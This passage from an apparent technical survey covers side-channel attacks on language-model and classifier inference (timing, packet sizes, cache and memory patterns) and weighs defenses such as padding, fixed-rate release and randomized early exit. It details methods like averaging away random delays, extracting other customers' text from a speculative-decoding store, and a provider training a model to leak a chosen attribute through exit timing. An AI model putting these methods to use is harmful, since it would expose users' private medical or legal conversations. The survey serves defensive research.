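Less can go wrong with switching off speculation and early exit than with fixed-rate release, which needs a gateway that keeps accurate time and makes its dummy messages indistinguishable from real ones. The gaps between the server's packets still reflect its load, however. A provider that already runs a well-built fixed-rate gateway gains little against network observers by also switching speculation off. A provider without one can offer a private mode much sooner by launching some servers with speculation and early exit disabled.

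### Making early exit rarer does not make it safe

Limiting early exit to very easy inputs can fail as a defense, and Akinsanya and Brennan's results show why. They sorted the response times into groups and calculated the attack's accuracy in each. They tested three thresholds on the skin mole images for RANet, a classifier that processes an image at increasing resolution until it is confident.

| Threshold | Time for the test set | RANet's accuracy | Attack accuracy in the most exposed group | Share of images in that group |
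|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 55.8 s | 87.2% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Balanced | 49.0 s | 87.0% | 95.1% | 23.4% |
| Relaxed | 37.9 s | 84.1% | 75.0% | 1.4% |

A strict early-exit threshold exposes fewer patients but gives the attacker more certainty about each one. The network recognized benign moles sooner than malignant ones, so nearly all the images that exited early under the strict threshold were benign. With the relaxed threshold, both kinds often exited early, so a fast answer revealed less about the diagnosis.

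The largest effect in the study was in BlockDrop, a network that skips some of its layers. For one group of images, the timing attack identified the object in an image, out of ten possibilities, with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. That group contained only 4.8% of the images, and accuracy over all images was 25.9%, equivalent to 1.4 bits of min-entropy leakage. Over a real internet connection to a server about 700 miles away, the attack on RANet still classified 68.8% of the moles correctly.

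Akinsanya and Brennan do not test any defenses. They plan to study random delays, the removal of layer-skipping rules that leak, and an automated search for safer thresholds.

### Delaying answers from early exits

A provider that wants to keep early exit can instead hide when the model exits. TimeGuard, a defense for image and data classifiers with several exits, has a full version and a partial one. It is meant to stop attackers from finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Exit times can reveal this because models tend to exit earlier on records they were trained on.

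The full version of this defense holds every answer until the whole network would have finished, so the response time does not reveal the exit. The computation still stops early, which saves the provider energy and GPU time, but users lose the entire speed-up. In tests, attackers who received the answer's confidence scores could still use them to guess the exit correctly 45% to 70% of the time, but someone who sees only encrypted traffic does not have those scores.

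The partial version adds a random delay. If an answer is ready at time $t$, it leaves at

$$t' = t + |n|,$$

where $n$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. TimeGuard derives the random number from the input and a secret key, so repeating an input produces the same delay and an attacker cannot average it away. As $\sigma$ increased, the attack became less accurate and the average response slower. At a suitable setting, exit times no longer helped the attacker in the tests.

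The delay doesn't guarantee that the exits are hidden, because it can only make answers later. Suppose a network has exits at 10 and 20 ms, and $\sigma$ is 10 ms. About 68% of the answers from the first exit still leave before 20 ms, so an observer knows they didn't come from the second. The delay also adds 8 ms to the average answer. If half the inputs stop early, releasing every answer at 20 ms would add only 5 ms on average and hide the exits completely. Partial delays make more sense for networks with many exits, where a short delay can make neighboring exits harder to tell apart without making every answer as slow as the slowest.

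The partial version would be even weaker for a language model. A reply contains hundreds of tokens, each with its own random delay, so an observer could average the timings over a passage to estimate how easy it was for the model.

### Choosing exits at random

Delays do not help if an observer can see the exit decision directly. Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann (2023), in *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks*, studied sensors that run the first part of a neural network themselves and radio a server only when they are not confident. Each message reveals that the sensor did not stop early. In one speech recognizer, the sensor stopped early for 61.6% of its "on" predictions and 33.4% of its "off" predictions. An attacker who watched ten consecutive decisions could often infer the most common prediction among them.

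They tested two new exit rules on ten tasks. Per-class exiting sets a separate confidence threshold for each possible answer, so that the network exits early equally often for every answer. Confidence-guided randomness uses a weighted coin toss that favors early exit when the network is confident. The table compares both rules with the usual single threshold and with a coin toss that ignores the input. Attack accuracy is given relative to the accuracy against the coin toss that ignores the input.

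| Exit rule | Attack accuracy | Accuracy lost by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 1.85–1.87× | – |
| Per-class thresholds | 1.12–1.16× | 0.2–0.3 points |
| Confidence-guided randomness | 1.02× | 1.5–1.7 points |
| Random exit, ignoring the input | 1× | 2.0–2.3 points |

Per-class exiting reduces accuracy very little, but it doesn't guarantee protection. Kannan and colleagues proved that any rule without randomness can fail when similar inputs arrive together, as they do from a sensor. When they ordered a set of clothing images this way, the attacker recovered the most common prediction in every block. The thresholds also stopped working properly when the handwriting in a digit-recognition task differed from the training data.

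Confidence-guided randomness has a proven limit, but a loose one. If the target share of early exits is $\rho$ and the bias is $b$, the network stops early with probability

$$\rho + b(1-\rho) \ \text{ when confident, and } \ \rho(1-b) \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

With both values at 0.5, these probabilities are 75% and 25%, so a single decision can be at most three times as likely for one answer as for another. For ten decisions the limit rises to $3^{10}$, or 59,049, and for a reply of several hundred tokens it would be too large to be useful.

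The measured leak was much smaller. The rule reduces its bias when the same prediction keeps recurring, and it fixes the number of early exits within short windows of 5 to 20 inputs. Kannan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this rule and purely random exit. On a real low-power sensor, the attack was right 52% of the time with a single threshold and 12% of the time with either confidence-guided randomness or random exit.

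Switching early exit off would greatly increase that sensor's energy use. A prediction that stopped early used about 0.05 millijoules, while one that went to the server used about 31, more than 600 times as much. Always stopping early would save that energy but lower accuracy to about 83% on a task where the other rules averaged over 87%. The tradeoff is less extreme in data centers because their energy use depends mainly on computation rather than on a radio.

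### When the provider supplies a leaky model

*Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack in which the cloud provider is the adversary. The customer's data is in protected hardware that the provider cannot read, but the provider supplies the model and can time every request. The provider trains the model so that images with a chosen property, such as showing a white man, tend to leave at a particular exit. The property need not be related to the model's task.

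Timing identified the exit with more than 99% accuracy. The attack reached an average F1 score of 0.73 (F1 combines precision and recall), compared with 0.25 for the best attack on an unmanipulated model. The manipulation lowered the model's own accuracy by less than 1.3 percentage points, so a customer would be unlikely to notice it.

Tian and colleagues tested two defenses on one image task. Randomized exit lets a confident input leave with only probability $p$ at each exit and otherwise sends it on. Dummy computation adds a random amount of work after an input leaves. They simulated this work as a random delay. As they strengthened either defense, the attack's success and the model's speed-up both fell. They plot these results without giving exact figures and do not report the effect on the model's accuracy.

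That effect may be small for randomized exit, which, unlike the coin tosses that Kannan and colleagues tested, never makes an unconfident input stop early. But this also limits its protection, because any input that leaves at the first exit must have been easy, whatever the value of $p$.

Switching off early exit would remove the signal this attack uses, but only if the customer controls the setting. A malicious provider could advertise a private mode and leave early exit on.

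### What a private mode still reveals

Switching off speculation and early exit does not hide the length of a reply, which an observer can still work out from the number of packets or the total time. A provider that wants to hide it must also pad each reply up to a set length. Pouryousef and colleagues' results suggest that other differences between replies may also remain visible.

The private mode can itself be revealing, because its slow, even pace looks different from ordinary traffic. Suppose 2% of a provider's customers are medical, and 80% of these use the private mode, compared with 1% of everyone else. An observer who sees the slow pace can then raise their estimate of the probability that a customer is medical from 2% to 62%. If the provider also put a random tenth of its other customers in the private mode, that estimate would be only 13%, but many people would get slower replies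 without benefiting.

An observer's ability to tell that speculation and early exit are off matters less when the observer already knows who the customer is, for example because the traffic comes from a hospital's network. It matters most when the setting changes from one request to the next. If a person turns these features off only for questions about an illness, an observer can pick out those questions. A system that automatically disables speculation for prompts it detects as sensitive would be worse, since anyone watching the traffic could see which prompts it had flagged. The setting should therefore apply to all of a customer's requests, or at least to whole products such as a medical chatbot.

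Someone also has to decide which customers qualify. A provider cannot reliably judge this, because a question that is harmless for one person to ask may be dangerous for another. If customers decide instead, the choice belongs to the company that pays for the service. A patient using a clinic's chatbot has no say in its server settings and probably doesn't know that they matter. If the private mode costs extra, the clinic has a reason to leave it off. Contracts or privacy rules could require the private mode for medical and legal services. That would not protect the many people who ask general chatbots about their health.

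## Whether partial defenses hold against stronger attackers and other observers

Random padding, grouping and dummy packets make attacks less accurate, but researchers disagree about whether that is enough. McDonald and Bar Or judge a defense by how well current attacks work against it, so they consider random padding probably sufficient. Yan and Zhang and the designers of fixed schedules and buckets try to prove a limit that holds for any attack. Test results cover only the attacks that someone has tried, while a proof covers every classifier, though only for the observers and signals in its assumptions.

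### Attackers who train on defended traffic

A defense can look stronger than it is if the attacker has not adapted to it. A classifier trained on unpadded packets may misread padded ones even when they contain the same information. A real attacker can adapt by opening an account with the provider, asking test questions and recording the padded replies. A fair test therefore requires training a new classifier on defended traffic.

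WTF-PAD, the padding defense for web browsing, shows how much a better attack can matter. *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) reports over 90% accuracy on traffic protected by WTF-PAD when users visited only sites that the attacker had studied. In a harder test that included unfamiliar sites, the defense lowered the attack's recall from 94% to 68%, hiding about a quarter of the visits that the attack would otherwise have found. Precision fell only from 99% to 96%, so the visits that the attack flagged were still almost always correct.

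Fewer such tests exist for language models. McDonald and Bar Or recorded new traffic with Microsoft's padding switched on, and their attack still scored 92.9%. Wei and colleagues give the number of training traces for their tests of padding and grouping, which suggests that they trained on defended traffic, but they don't say so.

In a September 2026 benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of ten models had written a reply, training a new one each time they removed a group of features. Accuracy was 95.7% with all features, 95.8% without packet sizes and 95.7% without timing. Features of bursts, meaning runs of packets in the same direction, gave 94.2% on their own. They conclude that hiding only sizes or only timing leaves the main signal in place. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the burst features include the amount of data in each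 burst, which real padding would also change.

Two simple countermeasures also lowered the classifier's accuracy. Rewording the prompts reduced it from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. But the classifier had been trained only on traffic from one fixed configuration. An attacker who also trained it on traffic from reworded prompts would probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

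An attacker's accuracy also depends on the features its classifier uses. A classifier with 168 features identified the correct model out of 20 candidates 92.2% of the time, while one with 35 simpler features did so 48.8% of the time. A provider that tested a defense only against the simpler classifier would greatly underestimate the leak.

More training data also helps the attacker. McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations from GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, with about nine unrelated questions for every one about money laundering. All three of their classifiers improved as they added data, and the one built on a pretrained language model improved most. They therefore regard their published scores as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They do not report how performance changes with more data when traffic is padded, so it is unclear how well padding would protect against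 an attacker with a much larger training set.

### What *NetEcho* recovered

*NetEcho*, from October 2025, makes the broadest claim against partial defenses. It attacked every type of deployment in its survey except the vendors' own chatbots, the only type it considered fully defended. Its results therefore show that defenses can easily be missing or undone, but they don't measure how well a complete defense holds.

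In a simulation, padding that hid the length of the text lowered the attack's accuracy to the level it had reached using only token counts. With ten possible topics, this was between 54% and 78% for DeepSeek's services and for vLLM servers with speculative decoding. On DeepSeek, for example, packets of three tokens often marked the start of a new line or section, so the counts reflected the answer's layout. With the same padding, the attack would do no better than guessing on GPT-4o, whose token counts reveal almost nothing.

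*NetEcho* also tested dummy packets, which it simulated by inserting copies of real packets at random positions. Adding up to one dummy for every five real packets lowered the attacker's accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. With as many dummies as real packets, accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%. It isn't clear whether the attacker retrained for each level of dummy packets. On one service, accuracy rose from 69% to 94% when the share of dummies went from 1% to 5%, which suggests that chance in training or testing had a large effect on the results.

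The main attack tries to reconstruct whole conversations. The attacker first collects conversations and their traces from the same service and looks for traces that resemble the victim's. A language model then writes a conversation on the same topic that fits the visible token lengths, and the attacker refines it over several rounds. Fees for outside models came to about $55, and recovering 1,200 conversations took about 150 GPU hours.

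*NetEcho* reports that this recovers about 70% of the information in a conversation. The figure is an average of three measures of similarity between the recovered text and the original, not a share of bits. The measures are edit distance, which compares characters; ROUGE-1, which compares individual words; and cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of meaning. Recovered text with unrelated details can score well on the last two if it shares the original's topic and format.

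The table shows the average of the three measures. The middle column gives the score of similar conversations that the attacker retrieved from the collection before reconstructing anything.

| Text | Retrieved conversations | After the full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Medical replies | 57% | 66% |
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Legal replies | 63% | 83% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |

The retrieved conversations already score about 60% on average, so the full attack adds only about ten points. The medical prompts follow the same template, which explains why another patient's prompt counts as 80% recovered. Part of the 60% does come from leaked information, since the attacker used the victim's trace to find a conversation on the right topic. But the reported success rate of 95% means little, because a conversation counts as recovered at 50% similarity or more, a threshold below the retrieved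 conversations' average.

The recovery of legal replies is much better evidence. On a chatbot that revealed the length of each token, the edit-distance score rose from 0.42 for the retrieved text to 0.86 after the attack, so the attacker recovered much of the wording. On GPT-4o's API, which sent tokens in pairs, the score reached only 0.49. Pairing tokens left the topic fairly easy to identify but seems to have protected the wording quite well.

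### Why repetition weakens random noise

Random delays and random padding have another weakness, which even a simple attack can exploit. Suppose an observer measures the same quantity $n$ times, and the defense adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ each time. The average of the measurements then has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Four measurements halve the error, and 100 reduce it to a tenth.

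In the running example, reply A is ready at 320 ms and reply B at 480 ms. Suppose the service doesn't stream, and the gateway adds a random delay, roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 1,200 ms and a standard deviation of 400 ms. The replies then arrive after 1,520 and 1,680 ms on average. An observer who knows these two averages picks the one closer to the measured average and is right with probability

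$$\Phi\left(\frac{160\sqrt{n}}{2 \times 400}\right) = \Phi(0.2\sqrt{n}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Times observed | Standard error | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 ms | 58% |
| 4 | 200 ms | 66% |
| 25 | 80 ms | 84% |
| 100 | 40 ms | 98% |

Doubling the noise would force the observer to collect four times as many replies for the same accuracy, but it would also double the average delay. Releasing both replies at 1,000 ms delays them by only 680 and 520 ms. The observer then sees the same time for every reply, so averaging does not help tell them apart.

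Yan and Zhang chose a fixed minimum time for the first token for this reason. They also tried a method with less overhead that copies the natural spread of delays for uncached prompts. It did not reliably match the slowest replies, and an attacker could exploit the difference.

One long reply can give an observer enough packets to average out the noise. Random padding of up to 48 bytes has a standard deviation of about 14 bytes, but its average over 100 packets has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 bytes, well under the length of a typical token.

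Users repeat requests more than one might expect. They regenerate answers, resend questions after a connection fails, or ask about the same illness for weeks. Software repeats requests far more. A script that sends the same prompt every hour produces 100 observations in a little over four days. If the model words its answer differently each time, this adds more noise, but the observer can average that out too.

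TimeGuard derives the noise from the input and a secret key. This approach would protect the script, but a person who rewords the question would get new noise each time.

### Why partial defenses might still be enough

The experiments favor the attacker, partly because they use small sets of prompts. Wei and colleagues used 50 questions and Pouryousef and colleagues used 60 prompts, but someone watching a general chatbot can't list every possible question in advance. In a more realistic test, Wei and colleagues trained their attack on questions about 50 common diseases and tested it on the original medical questions. They counted a guess as correct if the guessed disease had symptoms similar to those of the real one. The attack succeeded 35% to 36% of the time for REST and 23% to 25% for LADE and BiLD, compared with 6% for random guesses from the same list.

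A larger set of topics does not necessarily stop an attack. *NetEcho* expanded its legal test from ten topics to 100, with 80,000 conversations and some topics far rarer than others. The attack still identified the topic 92% of the time on a chatbot and 80% on an API. But every conversation concerned a contract clause of a known type, so the attacker never had to recognize an unrelated subject.

The traffic was also cleaner than much real traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded packets next to the user's machine and assumed that the attacker could tell where each conversation began and ended. *NetEcho* recorded live commercial services, then simulated further disruption by removing packets and swapping the positions of others, each at a rate of 10%. On medical conversations, the attack's accuracy stayed at 98% for DeepSeek's chatbot but fell to 16% for the chatbot built on GPT-4o. An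 attack that works well on a clean connection may therefore fail on one that loses and reorders packets.

High temperature and server load can weaken timing attacks almost to the level of guessing. On the remote vLLM server, packet gaps identified one of 50 questions only 4.8% of the time at temperature 1.0, and 2.8% when Wei and colleagues simulated a heavy load. Packet sizes still identified it 24% of the time. McDonald and Bar Or found no statistically significant difference between low and high temperatures on GPT-4o. The results may differ because their classifier looked for a subject across many phrasings, while the attack by Wei and colleagues had to recognize a particular answer. If so, a high temperature protects exact questions better than topics.

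Sensitive conversations are rare, which gives users further protection. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is on the chosen subject, and a classifier flags half of those and 1% of all others. Only about 0.5% of the conversations it flags are on that subject, which makes the classifier useless for most surveillance.

But McDonald and Bar Or point out that an observer could watch for several suspicious conversations from one person. If someone triggers the alarm three times in a row, the probability that all three conversations are on the subject rises to about 93%. This assumes that the three are either all on the subject, with the same odds of one in 10,000, or all off it, and that false alarms are independent. They may not be, since a person who often asks similar innocent questions could set off the same false alarm repeatedly. Rarity also gives little protection to someone the observer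 already suspects.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) considers existing defenses "largely effective" against current methods of reconstructing conversations. It targets the activities of AI agents instead, and infers facts about users from the agents they use over time. Defenses that work well against conversation reconstruction may not have been designed for this kind of attack.

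Observers can also record traffic now and analyze it with better classifiers later. They would need training data from the same version of the service, but they could collect that while recording the victim's traffic. Today's attack scores are therefore a poor guide to the risk for secrets that stay sensitive for decades, such as a genetic disease.

### Customers who can read the tokens

Someone on the network sees only the sizes and times of packets, but a customer can also read every token of their own replies. This can expose private text when speculative decoding takes drafts from it, as REST can do with its store of earlier conversations. When several tokens from one step arrive together, the customer knows that the drafted ones came from the store.

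Wei and colleagues used this to extract text from the store at more than 25 tokens a second. When they asked the model for random paragraphs, they found 20,000 different sequences in 20 minutes and 70,000 in three hours. Asking it to continue sequences they had already found raised these figures to 35,000 and 200,000. If the store contained other customers' conversations, the attack would expose what those customers had written.

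Padding packets with extra bytes has no effect on this attack because the customer can count the tokens. Grouping 20 steps together would make it harder to tell which tokens came from the store. Wei and colleagues tested grouping only against network observers, so it is unclear how much grouping would slow the extraction.

Fixed-rate release can also leak information to the customer, who, unlike a network observer, can distinguish encrypted dummies from real messages. On the 20 ms clock, reply B includes dummies at 60 and 140 ms, so the customer learns that the model had no token ready at those times. The slower 40 ms clock needs no dummies, so the customer sees one token at every tick and learns nothing about the drafts.

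Wei and colleagues recommend keeping only public text in the store and removing personal details from it. This protects customers' conversations even if the timing still reveals every accepted draft. Without those conversations, though, the store may produce less accurate drafts, which could reduce the speed-up.

Customers can also learn about each other through the work their requests share. *Where the Savings Go* describes an attack on servers that cache the openings of prompts. When a prompt is already in the cache, the server skips part of the work and has room for other requests sooner. An attacker sends a test prompt surrounded by ordinary requests and observes which of these requests get their first tokens together. If the test prompt was cached, the grouping changes. On an idle server, four requests sent 3 ms apart are enough for the attack if the attacker can measure arrival times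 to within a quarter of the gap between steps.

Delaying the reply to the test prompt doesn't hide this difference, because the attacker measures the other requests. Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, leaves the GPU free for other work during its delays. This attack detects that saving, so Mirage may be vulnerable. Their proof covers what an attacker can learn from the timing of the delayed replies themselves.

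### Observers on the same machine

An attacker who can run a program on the same hardware as the model may not need to observe the reply. *GATEBLEED* studied a matrix multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors. To save power, the processor shuts the unit down in stages when it is idle. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles when the unit is fully on and up to 20,000 after a long idle period. An attacker's program on the same core can time its own multiplications. If they are fast, the model has used the unit recently.

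The attacker's measurements revealed with 99.7% accuracy whether an image classifier had stopped early. They also revealed with 100% accuracy which part had run in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. A delay at the gateway does not affect these measurements, because the attacker never times the reply.

*GATEBLEED* also considers remote attackers. For one language model, the total response time differed by about 500,000 cycles, or roughly 0.2 ms on a 2.5 GHz processor, depending on whether the input had been in the training data. A gateway that released replies only at 20 ms intervals would hide most of this difference from remote attackers, but a program on the same core could still measure it.

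The attack requires access to the same core, and many large models run on GPUs instead. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants. Turning the unit off whenever the core switches between programs would also help, but would increase power use by 2% to 12%. Disabling early exit removes one of the signals, but an attacker could still find out which experts had run.

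*SparLeak* (2026) describes a similar problem on GPUs. The attack exploits sparse attention, a speed-up in which the model reads only the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. An observer on the same GPU can detect the resulting memory patterns. The attack inferred properties of the user's prompt with 90.9% accuracy and recovered generated tokens with 87.3%. One countermeasure made the attack less effective but also lowered the quality of the model's answers. Switching off speculative decoding would not remove these memory patterns.

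*Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack that works even when the model uses no inference speed-up. A model produces tokens as numbers, which software then converts into text. Each conversion leaves a pattern in the processor's cache, and another program on the machine can use the sequence of patterns to reconstruct the reply. Running a model locally keeps its traffic off the network, but it doesn't protect against this attack.

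Protected hardware can stop a cloud provider from reading a customer's data in memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such hardware, reports an overhead of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100 GPU. But it warns that other customers on the machine may still observe the pattern of memory accesses, and that researchers haven't systematically studied speculative decoding in this setting. A provider can keep other customers' programs off the machine by giving a customer with sensitive data a separate one, which costs more when that machine is often idle.

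The table shows what each defense does against each observer. The middle column covers customers who try to find out which tokens came from drafts.

| Defense | Someone on the network | Customer reading their own reply | Program on the same hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock with dummies | Hides gaps and sizes, but not the end time | Works only if the queue never runs out | No effect |
| Grouping by steps | Weakens the signal | Makes drafts harder to identify | No effect |
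| Constant packet size | Hides sizes, but not timing | No effect | No effect |
| Random padding | Weakens the size signal | No effect | No effect |
| Rounding up the end time | Limits the leak from total time | No effect on a streamed reply | No effect |
| Speculation and early exit off | Removes their pattern | Removes the signal | Removes their pattern, but not other signals |
| Only public text in the store | No effect | Leaves nothing private to extract | No effect on the reply's own leak |
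| Separate machine | No effect | No effect | Keeps other customers' programs out |
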